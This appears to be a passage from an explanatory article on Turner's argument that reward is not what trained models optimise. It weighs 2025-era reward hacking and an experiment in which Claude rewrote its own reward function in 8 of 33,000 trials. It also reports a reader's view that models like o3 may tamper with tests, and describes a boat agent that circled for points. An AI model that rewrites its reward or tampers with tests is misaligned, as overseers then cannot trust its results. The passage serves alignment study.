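In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that the shortcuts recent models take don't count against his view, because they are almost always unintended solutions to the task that leave the reward signal alone. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

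Turner has given up one of his original arguments, that an agent can't know about reward early in training. A language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to aim at it. Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He limited the original argument to simple training methods that don't use a model of the environment, but a network trained by such a method might still learn to plan for reward.

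Evidence about motives is hard to get because, as Turner points out, different motives can produce identical behaviour, and a mention of reward in a model's written reasoning is ambiguous. A reader's comment on the later essay takes a middle position. It suggests that models such as o3 may aim at whatever seems to count as solving the task, which is closer to reward than to what the user intended. An agent with that aim might tamper with the tests without ever touching its reward signal.

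The catastrophe theorem is about an agent that explicitly maximises its proxy. The paper that proves it acknowledges that a model whose developers train it and then freeze it does not do this, and leaves open when such a model would behave as if it did. The boat agent kept circling, which ruined its race, because circling had earned points during training. This didn't require the agent to have points as its aim.
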